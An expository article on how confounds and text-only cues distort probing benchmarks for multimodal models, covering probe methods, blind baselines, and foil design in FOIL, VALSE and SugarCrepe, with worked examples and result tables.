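# Confounds in probing benchmarks for multimodal models: how misleading results arise and how to design against them

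## What a probing benchmark measures and how a confound enters

A probing benchmark is a set of test items for one specific ability of a model, such as telling left from right in a photograph, or for one kind of information inside it. General benchmarks, by contrast, combine many skills into a single score. Researchers use probing benchmarks to study multimodal models, which take images, video or audio together with text. The narrow focus makes the results interesting but also easy to distort. If every item tests the same distinction, one unintended cue that correlates with the right answers can account for the whole score.

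### Inside a vision-language model

Most of the work concerns vision-language models, which take images and text as input. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) describes their common design, which has three parts. A vision encoder E turns an image x into n vectors, V = E(x), one for each small patch of the image. A projector P, a small network, maps each patch vector separately into the space where the language model represents words, giving Z = P(V). The language model, first trained on text alone, then takes the projected patches and the question's tokens (words or pieces of words) as one sequence and handles the patches the same way it handles words.

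Each layer computes a vector, called a hidden state, for every patch or token, and a researcher can attach a probe at any layer. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026), a study of false alarms about hazards on building sites, probed the open model Qwen2.5-VL at all 32 blocks of the vision encoder, the projector and all 28 layers of the language model, averaging the hidden states over all positions each time.

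The position matters as much as the layer. *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a layout in which the image patches come before the text and each position can draw only on earlier ones. The hidden states of patches therefore contain nothing about the question, but those of words may contain information about the picture. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, traced this transfer from patches to words by running models on a photograph and its mirror image and swapping hidden states between the two runs. Swaps at the image patches changed the left/right answer in early layers but lost their effect in later ones. Swaps at the words naming the objects had an effect only in a narrow band of middle layers.

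### Two kinds of probe

A behavioural probe is an item that the model answers itself. For example, a researcher shows the model a photograph of a cup to the left of a plate, offers the captions "the cup is left of the plate" and "the cup is right of the plate", and records which one it picks, either from its written answer or from the probabilities it gives to the two. A model that guesses gets half of such items right, so the chance level is 50%, or 25% with four options.

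For a trained probe the model need not answer anything. The researcher runs the frozen model (its weights stay fixed) on some hundreds of labelled photographs, stores one hidden state h for each, and fits a small classifier to the stored vectors. A linear probe predicts

argmax(Wh + b),

where the matrix W has one row for "left" and one for "right" and b holds one constant for each. The sum gives two scores, and the larger one is the prediction. Training adjusts W and b to fit the labels, and the accuracy that counts is the one on photographs outside the training set. Geometrically, the probe looks for a flat boundary with the "left" vectors on one side and the "right" vectors on the other. Researchers favour linear probes because a flat boundary can compute little by itself, though how much a probe learns unaided needs a check of its own, with control tasks.

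### Decodable, used, or a general ability

People tend to overstate a good probing score when they repeat it. They start with the finding that a classifier can tell left from right using a layer's activations, then say that the model "uses position", and later that it "understands space", although these are three separate claims.

The claim that information is decodable requires the least evidence. The probe's accuracy on held-out items must be clearly higher than the same probe achieves with shuffled labels, and there must be some evidence that the probe detects the property itself rather than something correlated with it. *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) gives two alternatives to the explanation that the model encodes the information and uses it. The model may encode the information without using it, or the probe may have inferred the property from surface patterns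 and memorization.

To show use, one has to intervene. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, describe two ways. Amnesic probing takes the direction w that the probe found and replaces h by

h − (h·w / |w|²)w,

which removes whatever lay along w; if the model's answers then get worse, it had relied on the removed part. Intact answers prove less than one might hope, since the model may hold the same information elsewhere. The other way, activation patching, copies a piece of the model's internal state from one run into another and watches whether the answer follows.

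Stöhr, Kniesel and Ropinski (2026), in *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction*, patched three small vision-language models with pairs of images in which two objects trade places. The question stayed the same, so only the picture could explain a change of answer. They kept only pairs on which the model got both images right, because a model that answers "left" to both has a bias and no spatial perception to trace. About 1% of the attention heads (the units that move information between positions) in the language model drove the answer. Patching single heads in the vision encoder did almost nothing. The picture reaches the answer only through the encoder, so probably no single head there carries the relation alone.

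Kang and colleagues averaged a model's hidden state for an object word over many positions of the object in the picture, then subtracted this average from the hidden state to get a vector for location. They intervened on 11 models by adding such vectors to the hidden states for object words, which reversed the models' preference between the right answer and its opposite in a median of 64.6% of cases. Random vectors of the same size reversed it in 29.5%. Without this comparison, the effect would look about twice as strong as it is.

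A probe can decode information that a model does not use in its answers. In *Decodable Is Not Grounded*, Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026) fitted a linear probe to Qwen2.5-VL-7B that read whether one object was above or below another with 94% accuracy, higher than for left and right or for front and back. The model's own two-way answers were correct 58.5% of the time with the picture and 59.6% of the time with a grey blank in its place, so the answers did not depend on the image.

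Results from a single task cannot establish that a model has a general ability. The same model used the image to answer front-or-behind questions above chance when photographs showed objects close together on a table, but it scored 31%, well below the 50% chance level, on questions about which object was in front from the camera's point of view. Whether such a model "understands depth" depends on which task is meant. Psychologists have long treated this as a matter of construct validity, that is, whether a test measures what its makers meant it to measure. Under the criteria in *Measuring what Matters* (2025), the items should cover the important aspects of the ability, and the results should correlate with those of tests of similar abilities but not with those of tests of other abilities. A benchmark consisting of cups and plates cannot by itself meet either criterion.

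### Confounds, shortcuts and a little arithmetic

A confound is anything that varies with the correct label but is not the property under test. When a model or probe uses a confound to get the right answer, it is taking a shortcut. Confounds are in the benchmark's items, so a benchmark can contain one that no current model exploits.

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a network to tell stars from moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left of the image, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images with the same arrangement but did no better than guessing when the shapes moved, because it had learned their location. Testing only on the original arrangement could not have exposed this, since shape, location and even the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) were each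 enough to give the right answer. The paper also gives an example from animal research, in which rats that seemed to see colours on the walls of a maze were smelling the paint.

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) separates misleading cues that come from the world from those that come from sampling. If people usually put the cup to the right of the plate, "right" is the better guess even without seeing the photograph, and that cue comes from the world. If the photographer took all the "left" pictures on one table and all the "right" pictures on another, the table is a cue that comes from sampling. A designer can remove the table cue by reshooting, but a representative sample of kitchens would still reflect people's habit of putting the cup on the right, so removing that cue requires deliberate balancing. The survey also warns that statisticians use "confounder"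 more strictly, for a common cause of two variables, while much of machine learning uses it for any misleading cue. Work on benchmarks usually uses the looser sense.

Trained probes have confounds too. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a probe trained to tell nouns from verbs using a language model's hidden states. Its high accuracy may come from recognizing individual words. A probe that has learned which vector belongs to "table" can label it a noun even if the representation contains no grammatical information.

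How much damage a cue does is easy to work out in a toy case. Let the cue settle a share s of the items. A model with none of the ability follows the cue where there is one and guesses on the rest, at chance level c. Its accuracy is

s + (1 − s)c.

With s = 0.4 and two-way items, this comes to 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.70. A reader who compares 70% with the chance level of 50% will conclude that the model has a fair part of the ability, when it has none. With four options the score is 55%, which looks even better because it is 30 points above chance instead of 20.

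The usual correction for guessing does not remove the effect of the cue. It estimates the share of items that the model really solved as (A − c)/(1 − c), where A is the accuracy. For an accuracy of 0.70, this gives 0.4, which equals s, because the correction removes only lucky guesses and still counts items answered from the cue as solved.

The confound also distorts comparisons between models. Suppose a second model follows the same cue and can solve half of the remaining items. It scores 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.85. On a test without the cue, it would score 75% and the first model 50%, so the confound shrinks the gap from 25 points to 15.

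### Designs that hide an ability

This assumes that the cue points to the right answer. If it points to a wrong answer, a model that follows it gets the whole share s of items wrong. Even if the model solved every other item, it would score only 1 − s, or 60% in the example, and the reader would underrate it.

Defective items can also make benchmark results misleading. *MMGist* (Yuan, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) audited 23,250 items from 18 widely used vision-language benchmarks and found 695 that none of 12 models answered correctly. Of these, 27.8% were faulty because the answer key was wrong, the question was ambiguous, or the scoring program could not recognise a right answer in a different form. It is therefore risky to treat a benchmark's hardest items as the most informative without a human check.

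Test conditions can also hide what a model can do. Millière recounts a dispute about sentences with clauses nested inside clauses, such as "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are...". In a 2022 study, language models scored below chance on the harder versions, and the researchers concluded that such models could not handle this kind of nesting. But the human participants in the comparison had received instructions, examples and feedback, while the models had received none. When Lampinen (2023) put several example sentences before each item, Chinchilla did better than the humans even in the hardest conditions. The first design had measured familiarity with the task as well as grammar. These models were text-only, but the same mistake can occur when testing multimodal models.

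For a trained probe, the corresponding error is to look in the wrong place. Liao and colleagues decoded all three spatial directions with 77 to 94% accuracy from the token where the model is about to answer, but with only 59 to 67% accuracy from an average over the image patches. Someone who had tried only the patches might have reported that the model barely encodes spatial relations. Barez and colleagues note that a probe's poor performance cannot establish that information is not encoded, because the probe may be too simple or attached at the wrong point.

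### Why items with images are especially exposed

Adding an image to a text-only item adds a second input that can give the answer away, when the designer wants the answer to depend on both together. In *Multi-modal Data Spectrum*, Madaan, Muhunthan and colleagues (2025) tested how often 23 benchmarks meet this goal by replacing either the image or the question with one from another item and measuring the remaining accuracy. Only four benchmarks needed both inputs. On AI2D, a set of questions about school-science diagrams, models still scored about 35 points above random when given the right question with a wrong picture.

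A multimodal model can also answer questions without the image by using what its language model learned from text. Yuan and colleagues distinguish questions whose wording gives away the answer, because only one option makes sense whatever the picture shows, from factual questions that a model can answer from prior knowledge. Given the text alone, the five models they used averaged 66.7% on AI2D and 51.2% on MMMU, a collection of college-level problems. Better models do not solve this problem. When Madaan and colleagues moved to a larger model on MMMU, the overall score rose, and so did the part of it that the model could achieve from a single input.

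Even an item that requires the image may require little of its detail. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) reports that models can still score well when detailed visual evidence is lost, since a coarse impression of the scene is often enough to pick the right option.

Preventing one shortcut can create another. Benchmark designers have worried mostly about models answering from the text alone, and Madaan and colleagues found that several benchmarks meant to prevent this had become answerable without the question. On MMBench, a broad test of perception and reasoning, models given the right image with an unrelated question scored 41 points above random.

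## Writing false captions that the text alone does not expose

A behavioural probe with two captions needs a false one, called a foil, which designers usually make by editing a true caption of a real photograph. The most common flaw is that the foil is a less ordinary sentence than the original, so a model can reject it without the picture.

### What each edit leaves behind

A designer can make the caption "A boy throws a ball to a dog" false by replacing a word ("A boy throws a bottle to a dog"), swapping two ("A dog throws a ball to a boy") or adding one ("A boy throws a ball to a wet dog").

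Replacing words tends to disturb word frequencies. Suppose "bottle" occurs in 100 true captions of a benchmark and in 400 foils. Labeling every caption that contains "bottle" as false is then right 80% of the time. A person checking captions one at a time will not notice, because the imbalance exists only across the whole set. Replacement can also break the grammar. Swapping "apple" for "banana" can leave "an banana", and a noun made plural may no longer agree with its verb.

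A swap keeps the same words, so their frequencies don't change, but it often produces nonsense. *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar* (Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues, 2025), an audit of 17 benchmarks, quotes the foil "The park is playing in the boy", which anyone can reject without seeing the image.

An added word makes the foil longer, and length alone can give it away. A language model scores a caption C by summing the log-probabilities of its tokens,

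log P(C) = Σ log P(cᵢ | c₁, …, cᵢ₋₁),

and since each term is negative, longer captions tend to score lower. Udandarao and colleagues gave LLaMA-13B, a text-only model, pairs in which the foil had an extra adjective or similar attribute. Choosing the caption with the higher total found the true one in 93.6% of cases. Dividing the total by the number of tokens brought this down to 51.6%. For foils with an extra object, the same correction took the score from 92.0% to 16.3%, which is no reassurance, since anyone who reverses the choice gets 83.7%. A blind baseline far below chance is as much a sign of a leak as one far above it.

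Negation words make false captions especially easy to spot from the text alone. In the CC-Neg dataset, from *Learn "No" to Say "Yes" Better* (2024), the false caption is the true one with a negation word added. CLIP, a 2021 model that scores how well a caption fits an image, reached 99.7% on held-out items after further training on this dataset. Always rejecting the negated caption would score about as well. *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (2025) later found that the retrained model treats all negated captions as identical, whatever object they mention, and has low accuracy when the right answer contains a negation. Even without this training, CLIP favours affirmative sentences. *Negation Through Affirmation* (Pokhrel, Anvekar and Sheshappanavar, 2026) measured its accuracy on four-option items at 69.1% when the right answer was affirmative and 6.8% when it was only a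 negation. This bias raises the score on a benchmark where every false caption is a negation.

People who write false sentences from scratch leave similar clues in their wording. For SNLI, a text-only dataset, crowd workers read an image caption and wrote one sentence that followed from it, one that might be true and one that contradicted it. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier that sorted 67% of these sentences correctly without the caption, against 34% for always guessing the most common class. "Nobody" and "no" pointed to contradiction, and about half of the sentences with twelve or more words belonged to the "might be true" class. Some clues probably came from the instructions, which gave "There are animals outdoors" as an example of a sentence that follows. "Animal" and "outdoors" became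 typical words of that class. *Visual Entailment* (2019) replaced the captions with photographs, but the problem remained. A text-only model scored 66.7% there, and the best model with the picture scored 71.2%.

Deleting the marked items does not solve this. Gururangan and colleagues point out that removing every contradiction that contains "no" makes the word a cue for the other two classes. They recommend balancing such words across the classes instead.

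### FOIL and its re-analysis

In *FOIL it! Find One mismatch between Image and Language caption*, Shekhar, Pezzelle and colleagues (2017) set out to build a dataset with little language bias, because models could answer many earlier visual questions from the text alone. They took captions from MS-COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with at least five human captions each, and replaced one noun in each caption.

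Their precautions still look sensible. They paired nouns from the same category, such as "bicycle" and "motorcycle", and used 256 of the pairs for training captions and the other 216 for test captions, so that a model could not memorise the substitutions. They replaced a noun only if more than one of the picture's captions mentioned it, and only with an object missing from MS-COCO's labels for that picture. This produced more than three million foils. They then used a captioning model to select the hardest foils, those it rated most probable, which left 297,268 pairs of a true caption and a foil.

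Shekhar and colleagues also ran a blind baseline, training an LSTM (a network that processes words in order) to label captions as true or false without the images. It scored 55.6%, where guessing gives 50%. It recognised 86.2% of the true captions but only 25.0% of the foils, so it mostly answered "true". They concluded that language bias was minimal and that language cues were not enough for the task. The best model with images scored 64.1% and people scored 92.9%, which seemed to show how poorly models connected words with pictures.

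A year later Madhyastha, Wang and Specia (2018), in *Defoiling Foiled Image Captions*, trained a small network on a bag of words, a list of the words in a caption that ignores their order. Without any image it scored 89.3%, and it was about equally good on true captions and foils. Models with only the image scored 50%, because the same picture comes with both captions. Adding standard image features to the bag of words lowered the score slightly, to 88.4%, a figure that on its own would have suggested nearly human vision.

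Madhyastha and colleagues trained their own text-only LSTM and got 85.1%, whereas the earlier team's LSTM got 55.6%. The type of model therefore cannot explain the earlier result, and the difference probably comes from something in the implementation or training.

To find out how the bag-of-words network detected foils, they estimated how much each word contributed to each of its decisions. In 96.6% of cases the most important feature was the foil word. Using different noun pairs for training and testing could not have prevented this, because the same noun could still appear in both sets as part of different pairs. The training foils used 70 different replacement nouns and the test foils 71, from a vocabulary of only 73. A classifier could therefore learn that a certain noun usually appears as a foil and apply this to pairs that were not in its training data. Selecting the most probable foils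 may have worsened the problem by favouring the same few nouns, though neither paper tests this.

Shekhar and colleagues acknowledged the bias and began working on a fix. Madhyastha and colleagues detected no such bias in companion datasets with replaced verbs, adjectives, adverbs and prepositions, but this is weak evidence that those datasets are unbiased. The adverb set, for example, had only 1,011 foils among 53,381 training captions, so a classifier had few foils to learn from.

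A weak blind baseline can thus make a leaky dataset look sound. The 55.6% was one LSTM's result, but people read it as a property of the captions. A designer should try several text-only models, including crude ones, train them on the benchmark's own captions if there are enough, report results on true and false captions separately, and use the best result as the baseline.

Even a good text-only model cannot find every cue. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) hid the label of each SNLI item in two code words, one in each sentence, so that the code revealed the label only when both sentences were read together. They also found a cue of this kind that occurs naturally. A classifier given only the second sentence got 70.1% of items right, and adding the last noun of the first sentence raised this to 74.6%. That one word, which looks useless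 to a human, let the classifier solve 15% of the items it had previously missed. The counterpart for images would be a cue that combines the caption with one object in the picture.

A high blind baseline also doesn't prove that models ignore the image. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) studied SNLI and a related dataset, where all the input is text. It tested models on items designed so that models given only part of the input would fail, and models given the full input solved most of them. By the same reasoning, a high score without the image shows that a model could ignore the image, but a separate test is needed to find out whether it does.

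FOIL is still in use. *Image Captioning Evaluation in the Age of Multimodal LLMs* (2025) uses it to test whether caption-scoring methods detect when a caption mentions an object that is not in the picture. *BEiTScore* (2026) reports results on a sample of FOIL included in VALSE, a later benchmark.

### How VALSE's designers made their foils

Parcalabescu, Cafagna and colleagues (2021) cite the FOIL re-analysis and designed their benchmark, *VALSE*, to avoid the same problem. Its six parts test existence, plurals, counting, spatial relations, actions and coreference (working out what a pronoun refers to). VALSE provides no training set from which a model could learn patterns in the foils.

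Wherever a simple rule could produce the false caption, they tried to make the resulting wording equally common in true and false captions. In the existence part, each pair has a negated caption ("There are no animals shown") and an affirmative one ("There are animals shown"), and the negated one is true in half of the items. A model that always prefers the affirmative caption therefore gets 50%. In a recent run by Pokhrel and colleagues, the original CLIP scored 69.3% on this part.

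Changing "some flowers" to "a flower" does not make a caption false, because a vase with several flowers also has a flower in it. Changing it to "exactly one flower" does, but if only foils contained "exactly one", a model could identify the foils by that phrase. Parcalabescu and colleagues therefore rewrote the true captions too, using "exactly one" or "a single" for singulars and "some" or "a number of" for plurals. They made half of the foils by changing singulars to plurals and half by changing plurals to singulars. Some true captions are stilted as a result ("on a number of sports fields"), but the foils are stilted in the same way.

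For counting they took answers to "how many" questions and made three sets:

- In the balanced set, they capped the number of items per numeral and made each numeral about equally common in true captions and foils.
- In the adversarial set, every true caption has a number of four or more and every foil a number from zero to three. Small numbers are more common in ordinary text and training data, so a model that falls back on the familiar numeral picks the foil.
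- In the small-number set, both captions use numbers from zero to three. This set is a control: if a model does well here and badly on the adversarial set, the familiarity of the numerals is a likely reason.

### One caption through every check

Only the spatial relations went through all of VALSE's automatic checks. One published pair starts from the true caption "A cat plays with a pocket knife on a table".

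The designers mask the preposition "on" and use SpanBERT, a language model trained to fill gaps, to generate replacements of one to three words. They choose the best replacement that differs from the original and also occurs as a preposition in MS-COCO captions, in this case "underneath". A language model should keep the sentence natural, whereas a random preposition might give "A cat plays with a pocket knife during a table".

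GRUEN, a program that rates the quality of sentences, then scores the foil's grammar. Foils below 0.8 drop out.

A foil can also be true of the picture. If SpanBERT had proposed "at a table", the new caption might have fitted the picture. To catch such cases, the designers give an entailment model the true caption as a premise and the foil as a conclusion. If the foil follows from the caption, it must also be true of the picture. They keep only foils that the model labels as contradictions, such as "underneath a table" in place of "on a table".

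The filter's accuracy varies by label and by type of item. In a manual check of 60 plural items, every "contradiction" label was correct, but a third of the "entailment" labels were wrong. For action verbs, up to 97.1% of the "entailment" labels were wrong, so the designers did not use the filter for them. The entailment model was also trained partly on SNLI, where the wording alone often reveals the class, so it may favour foils with obvious signs of contradiction.

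To balance the words, the designers look for a partner item whose foil replaces "underneath" with "on". With enough such partners, neither preposition is more common in foils than in true captions.

Finally, three crowd workers see the picture with both captions, without being told which is the original. They can choose the first, the second, both, neither or "I cannot tell". The item stays if at least two choose only the original. Of 614 candidate items on spatial relations, 535 passed. Across the whole benchmark, plus a sample of FOIL that the designers validated the same way, 7,702 of 8,782 items passed. The workers were unanimous on 73.6% of those that passed.

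Because removing items can upset the balance again, Parcalabescu and colleagues compared word frequencies before and after this step. If c(w) is the share of word w among the words that differ in the true captions, f(w) its share in the foils and m(w) the mean of the two, the divergence is

D = √( ½ Σ c(w) log₂[c(w)/m(w)] + ½ Σ f(w) log₂[f(w)/m(w)] ).

The measure is 0 when every word is equally common on both sides and 1 when the two sides share no words. For the prepositions, it rose slightly, from 0.083 to 0.114.

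None of these checks compares how likely the original caption and the foil are as sentences. SpanBERT supplies the best acceptable substitute, but the original human-written word may still be far more likely. The crowd workers cannot correct this, because they judge which caption fits the picture, and an odd foil makes their task easier.

### VALSE without its pictures

Parcalabescu and colleagues tested for this with two text-only language models, GPT-1 and GPT-2. For each pair, they computed the perplexity of both captions, a measure of how improbable a text is under the model, and counted the caption with the lower perplexity as the model's choice. The table gives the results as percentages (chance is 50%), along with the item counts and the divergence after human validation.

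| Part | What changes in the foil | Items before | Items after | Divergence | GPT-1 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | "no" added or removed | 534 | 505 | 0.63 | 61.8 | 58.0 |
| Plurals | singular or plural | 1,000 | 851 | 0.77 | 53.1 | 51.9 |
| Counting, balanced | numeral | 1,000 | 868 | 0.08 | 51.2 | 51.6 |
| Counting, small numbers | numeral | 1,000 | 900 | 0.07 | 48.7 | 49.8 |
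| Counting, adversarial | numeral | 756 | 691 | 1.00 | 69.5 | 45.3 |
| Spatial relations | preposition | 614 | 535 | 0.11 | 77.2 | 75.0 |
| Actions, replacement | verb | 779 | 648 | 0.47 | 65.4 | 66.8 |
| Actions, swap | who does what to whom | 1,042 | 949 | 0.00 | 72.2 | 76.9 |
| Coreference, standard | "yes" or "no" | 916 | 708 | 0.08 | 45.6 | 54.5 |
| Coreference, clean | "yes" or "no" | 141 | 104 | 0.08 | 45.2 | 50.0 |
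| FOIL sample | noun | 1,000 | 943 | 0.43 | 77.5 | 80.7 |

Spatial relations passed through the most checks, but they have the highest text-only score of any part made for VALSE. Some of the published false captions are implausible even without the image, such as an aeroplane "letting in white smoke" instead of letting it off, or giraffes bending "up" to drink. In the swapped actions, the true and false captions contain the same words, so the divergence is exactly zero, yet GPT-2 picks the true caption three times out of four. The false captions there include "A prize unveils people". Plurals show the reverse, with a high divergence and text-only scores near chance. They involve hundreds of different phrases, most of which can occur only a few times, so their frequencies in the true and false captions can hardly match.

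Divergence and perplexity therefore detect different leaks, and a designer needs both. GPT-1 and GPT-2 were not trained on VALSE's captions, so they could reject a foil as an unlikely sentence but could not learn that a certain word is typical of VALSE's foils. A classifier trained on a dataset can learn that kind of cue, as happened with FOIL. FOIL's foils are evidently also less likely as sentences, since GPT-2 scores 80.7% on FOIL without having been trained on it.

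The adversarial counting set did not work quite as planned. LXMERT, one of the five vision-language models in the study, scored 69.2% on small numbers and 42.6% on the adversarial set, as the design predicts. But GPT-1 scored 69.5% on the adversarial set without any picture, and ViLBERT, another of the five, scored higher there (73.7%) than on the balanced set (58.6%). Apparently some models favour larger numbers in these sentences. This bias raises their scores on a set meant to penalise bias, because the larger number is always the correct choice. Scores on the adversarial set can therefore be interpreted only alongside those on the balanced and small-number sets.

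The text-only scores change how one should read VALSE's 2021 results for vision-language models. On spatial relations, CLIP scored 64.3% and the best of the five models 67.7%. GPT-1 scored about ten points higher than the best model without seeing the images, so exceeding the 50% chance level does not by itself show a grasp of spatial language. The averages over all parts of VALSE hide this problem, since CLIP scored 64.0% and GPT-1 60.7%. Parcalabescu and colleagues proposed the text-only scores as the baseline that a vision-language model should exceed. When Udandarao and colleagues tested VALSE again in 2025, one of their blind models beat CLIP on average.

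Newer benchmarks compare the likelihood of the two captions during foil creation. Gandhi, Olcay and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Composition Break?*, collect replacement words from two language models and from the frequent vocabulary of their image dataset. They discard synonyms and anything already in the picture's annotations, and keep only foils whose likelihood under a language model is close to that of the true caption. For example, "underneath a table" would be kept only if its likelihood were close to that of "on a table". They then balance the items until three text-only models perform at chance. In the part of their benchmark that compares whole captions with single facts from them, text-only models score 48 to 50%, while people choose the right caption about 94% of the time.

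## Filtering machine-written captions, and what filtering misses

Simple rules can turn tens of thousands of true captions into false ones, and three benchmarks from 2022 used them. All three test compositional understanding, such as whether a model can tell "the horse is eating the grass" from "the grass is eating the horse". ARO swaps two words of a caption or shuffles all of them. CREPE replaces a word, swaps two or adds a negation. VL-CheckList replaces an object, an attribute or a relation.

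Many of the resulting foils make no sense. Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *SUGARCREPE*, quote "Books the looking at people are" from ARO, "Olives and grape inside a plate" from CREPE and "Empty zebras" from VL-CheckList. To find out how much this matters, they gave the captions without the images to two text-only models: Vera, which rates how plausible a statement is, and a small grammar model, which rates whether a sentence is well formed. The caption a model rated higher counted as its answer. They also ran 17 CLIP models on the captions and images together. The table gives the results in per cent.

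| Benchmark and task | Chance | Vera | Grammar model | Best of 17 CLIP models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARO, relations | 50 | 61.7 | 59.6 | 53.9 |
| ARO, attributes | 50 | 82.6 | 58.4 | 63.4 |
| ARO, word order (MS-COCO) | 20 | 59.8 | 74.3 | 44.9 |
| ARO, word order (Flickr30k) | 20 | 63.5 | 76.3 | 52.5 |
| CREPE, replaced | 16.7 | 43.7 | 18.2 | 27.6 |
| CREPE, swapped | 16.7 | 70.8 | 50.9 | 32.7 |
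| CREPE, negated | 16.7 | 66.2 | 9.8 | 31.3 |
| VL-CheckList, objects | 50 | 82.5 | 58.0 | 87.9 |
| VL-CheckList, attributes | 50 | 74.0 | 52.4 | 70.4 |
| VL-CheckList, relations | 50 | 85.7 | 68.5 | 77.0 |

A text-only model beat the best CLIP model on every one of the ten tasks except objects in VL-CheckList. The two text-only models often give different results, though. On CREPE's replaced words, the grammar model scored 18.2%, close to the 16.7% expected from guessing, while Vera scored 43.7%. With the grammar model alone, the text of these items would have seemed not to give away the answer.

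Lin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Role of Language Priors in Vision-Language Models*, got even higher blind scores on ARO. They gave BLIP, a model that can write captions, random noise instead of the photograph and measured the probability it assigned to each caption. On the two word-order tasks, the most probable caption was the correct one in 98.6% and 99.1% of cases. When they gave BLIP the real photographs and used the part of the network trained to match images with captions, it scored 45.1% and 51.3%.

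### How SugarCrepe repaired the captions

Hsieh and colleagues built a replacement, SugarCrepe, from MS-COCO photographs and captions. Each of its 7,512 items has a true caption and a false one that replaces, swaps or adds something. Hsieh and colleagues left out shuffled captions, which are almost never fluent, and negations, which reveal the false caption.

ChatGPT wrote the foils from a prompt with several worked examples and instructions to write a grammatical, sensible sentence describing a different scene. The improvement over the old rules is clearest for swaps. From "A woman standing behind a fence looking at an elephant", the rules produced "A fence standing behind a woman looking at an elephant", whereas ChatGPT put the elephant behind the fence, looking at the woman. When a human judge compared 100 pairs of swapped captions, ChatGPT's caption made more sense in 68 pairs and the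 rule-based caption in 4. Some of the new foils are still odd, such as one that replaced two bears that "play fight in the water" with a flock of ducks doing the same.

Next, the researchers went through the foils by hand and removed those that fitted the picture after all.

The last step, adversarial refinement, removes items until Vera and the grammar model can no longer find the true caption. For each item, it takes the score gaps

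g₁ = M₁(true) − M₁(false) and g₂ = M₂(true) − M₂(false),

where M₁ and M₂ are the two models' ratings. A positive gap means that the model favours the true caption. Both gaps lie between −1 and 1, so every item is a point in a square, which the algorithm divides into 100 × 100 cells. Each cell has a mirror cell on the opposite side of the centre, where both gaps have the opposite sign.

Suppose 60 items lie in a cell where the gaps are about 0.31 and 0.11, and 20 lie in the mirror cell, where they are about −0.31 and −0.11. Choosing the caption with the higher rating gets 60 of the 80 items right, or 75%. The algorithm keeps all 20 items in the smaller cell and a random 20 of the 60 in the larger one, so the same rule then gets 20 of 40 right, or 50%.

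More complex rules based on the two ratings do no better. Suppose the first caption of an item leads by 0.31 on one rating and 0.11 on the other. Both cells now hold 20 items, so the item is equally likely to come from the first cell, where the first caption is true, or the mirror cell, where it is false. The ratings therefore don't help a guesser pick the true caption.

On the finished benchmark, Vera scored 49.2 to 49.6% on the seven tasks, and the grammar model scored 50.0% on each. The algorithm deletes items until both models score near 50%, so these scores are not independent evidence that the benchmark is free of bias. Hsieh and colleagues acknowledge that they dealt with two biases people can name, and that a model might exploit others.

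### Smaller gains from training on hard negatives

Foils are also used in training, where they are called hard negatives. NegCLIP, the best-known example, is a CLIP model trained to reject false captions produced by rules like ARO's. Such training had brought large gains on the old benchmarks, and Hsieh and colleagues checked whether the gains carried over to their own benchmark. They applied the old rules to MS-COCO captions and cut every item to two options, so the two tests differed only in their foils. They then compared CLIP models fine-tuned on MS-COCO with and without hard negatives.

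| Hard negatives in training | Old-style foils, without → with | SugarCrepe, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced words | 77.1 → 94.5 | 84.8 → 88.3 |
| Swapped words | 68.8 → 94.5 | 70.8 → 76.2 |
| Negations (SugarCrepe: added words) | 61.2 → 99.5 | 85.6 → 85.8 |

Gains of 17 to 38 points shrank to between 0 and 5 points. Hsieh and colleagues conclude that the models had learned to recognise artefacts of the rules. The last row is the weakest evidence for this, because SugarCrepe has no negations and the closest available test used added words.

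Before any fine-tuning, CLIP scored 80.8%, 63.3% and 75.1% on the three kinds of SugarCrepe item. Ordinary fine-tuning on MS-COCO raised these scores by 4.0, 7.6 and 10.5 points, to the values in the "without" column. These gains are larger than those the matching hard negatives added afterwards. Anyone who compares NegCLIP with the original CLIP will credit the hard negatives with both gains.

Some of what is left may again be familiarity with a type of foil. SugarCrepe++, a 2024 extension, adds a second true caption in different words. *CompoSET* (Delisle and Perona, 2026) tested 22 dual encoders, which like CLIP turn the image and the caption into separate vectors and compare them. CLoVe, a model trained on hard negatives, scored highest on SugarCrepe (84.9%) and lowest on SugarCrepe++ (56.1%). *Enhancing Compositional Reasoning in CLIP via Reconstruction and Alignment of Text Descriptions*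 (Kwon, Min and Sohn, 2025) reports a similar split for CE-CLIP, another model trained on hard negatives. CE-CLIP scored higher than the original CLIP on SugarCrepe (86.0% vs. 73.2%) but lower on SugarCrepe++ (55.7% vs. 60.0%). Perhaps these models learned to give unusual wording a lower score, which would also penalize an accurate paraphrase.

### The 2025 audit

Udandarao and colleagues trace the leaks in the 17 benchmarks they audited to a common cause, which they call distributional asymmetry. People wrote the true captions, while a rule or a language model wrote the false ones. Any property that differs systematically between the two groups helps identify the true caption, whatever the image shows.

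They measured this with a caption's total log-probability and with its average over the caption's |C| tokens:

L_unnorm(C) = log P(C) and L_norm(C) = log P(C) / |C|.

The normalised score is meant to detect implausible foils. The unnormalised one also responds to length.

Dividing by length can overcorrect. Suppose the true caption has ten tokens with a total log-probability of −30, an average of −3. The foil adds "and a dog", three fairly predictable tokens that together contribute −4. Its total of −34 is lower than the true caption's, but its average of −2.6 is higher, so the foil wins only when the scores are normalised. This is probably why LLaMA-13B fell far below chance on added objects with the normalised score. It scored near chance on added adjectives, perhaps because the prompt had asked ChatGPT for "plausible but uncommon" ones, which are harder to predict.

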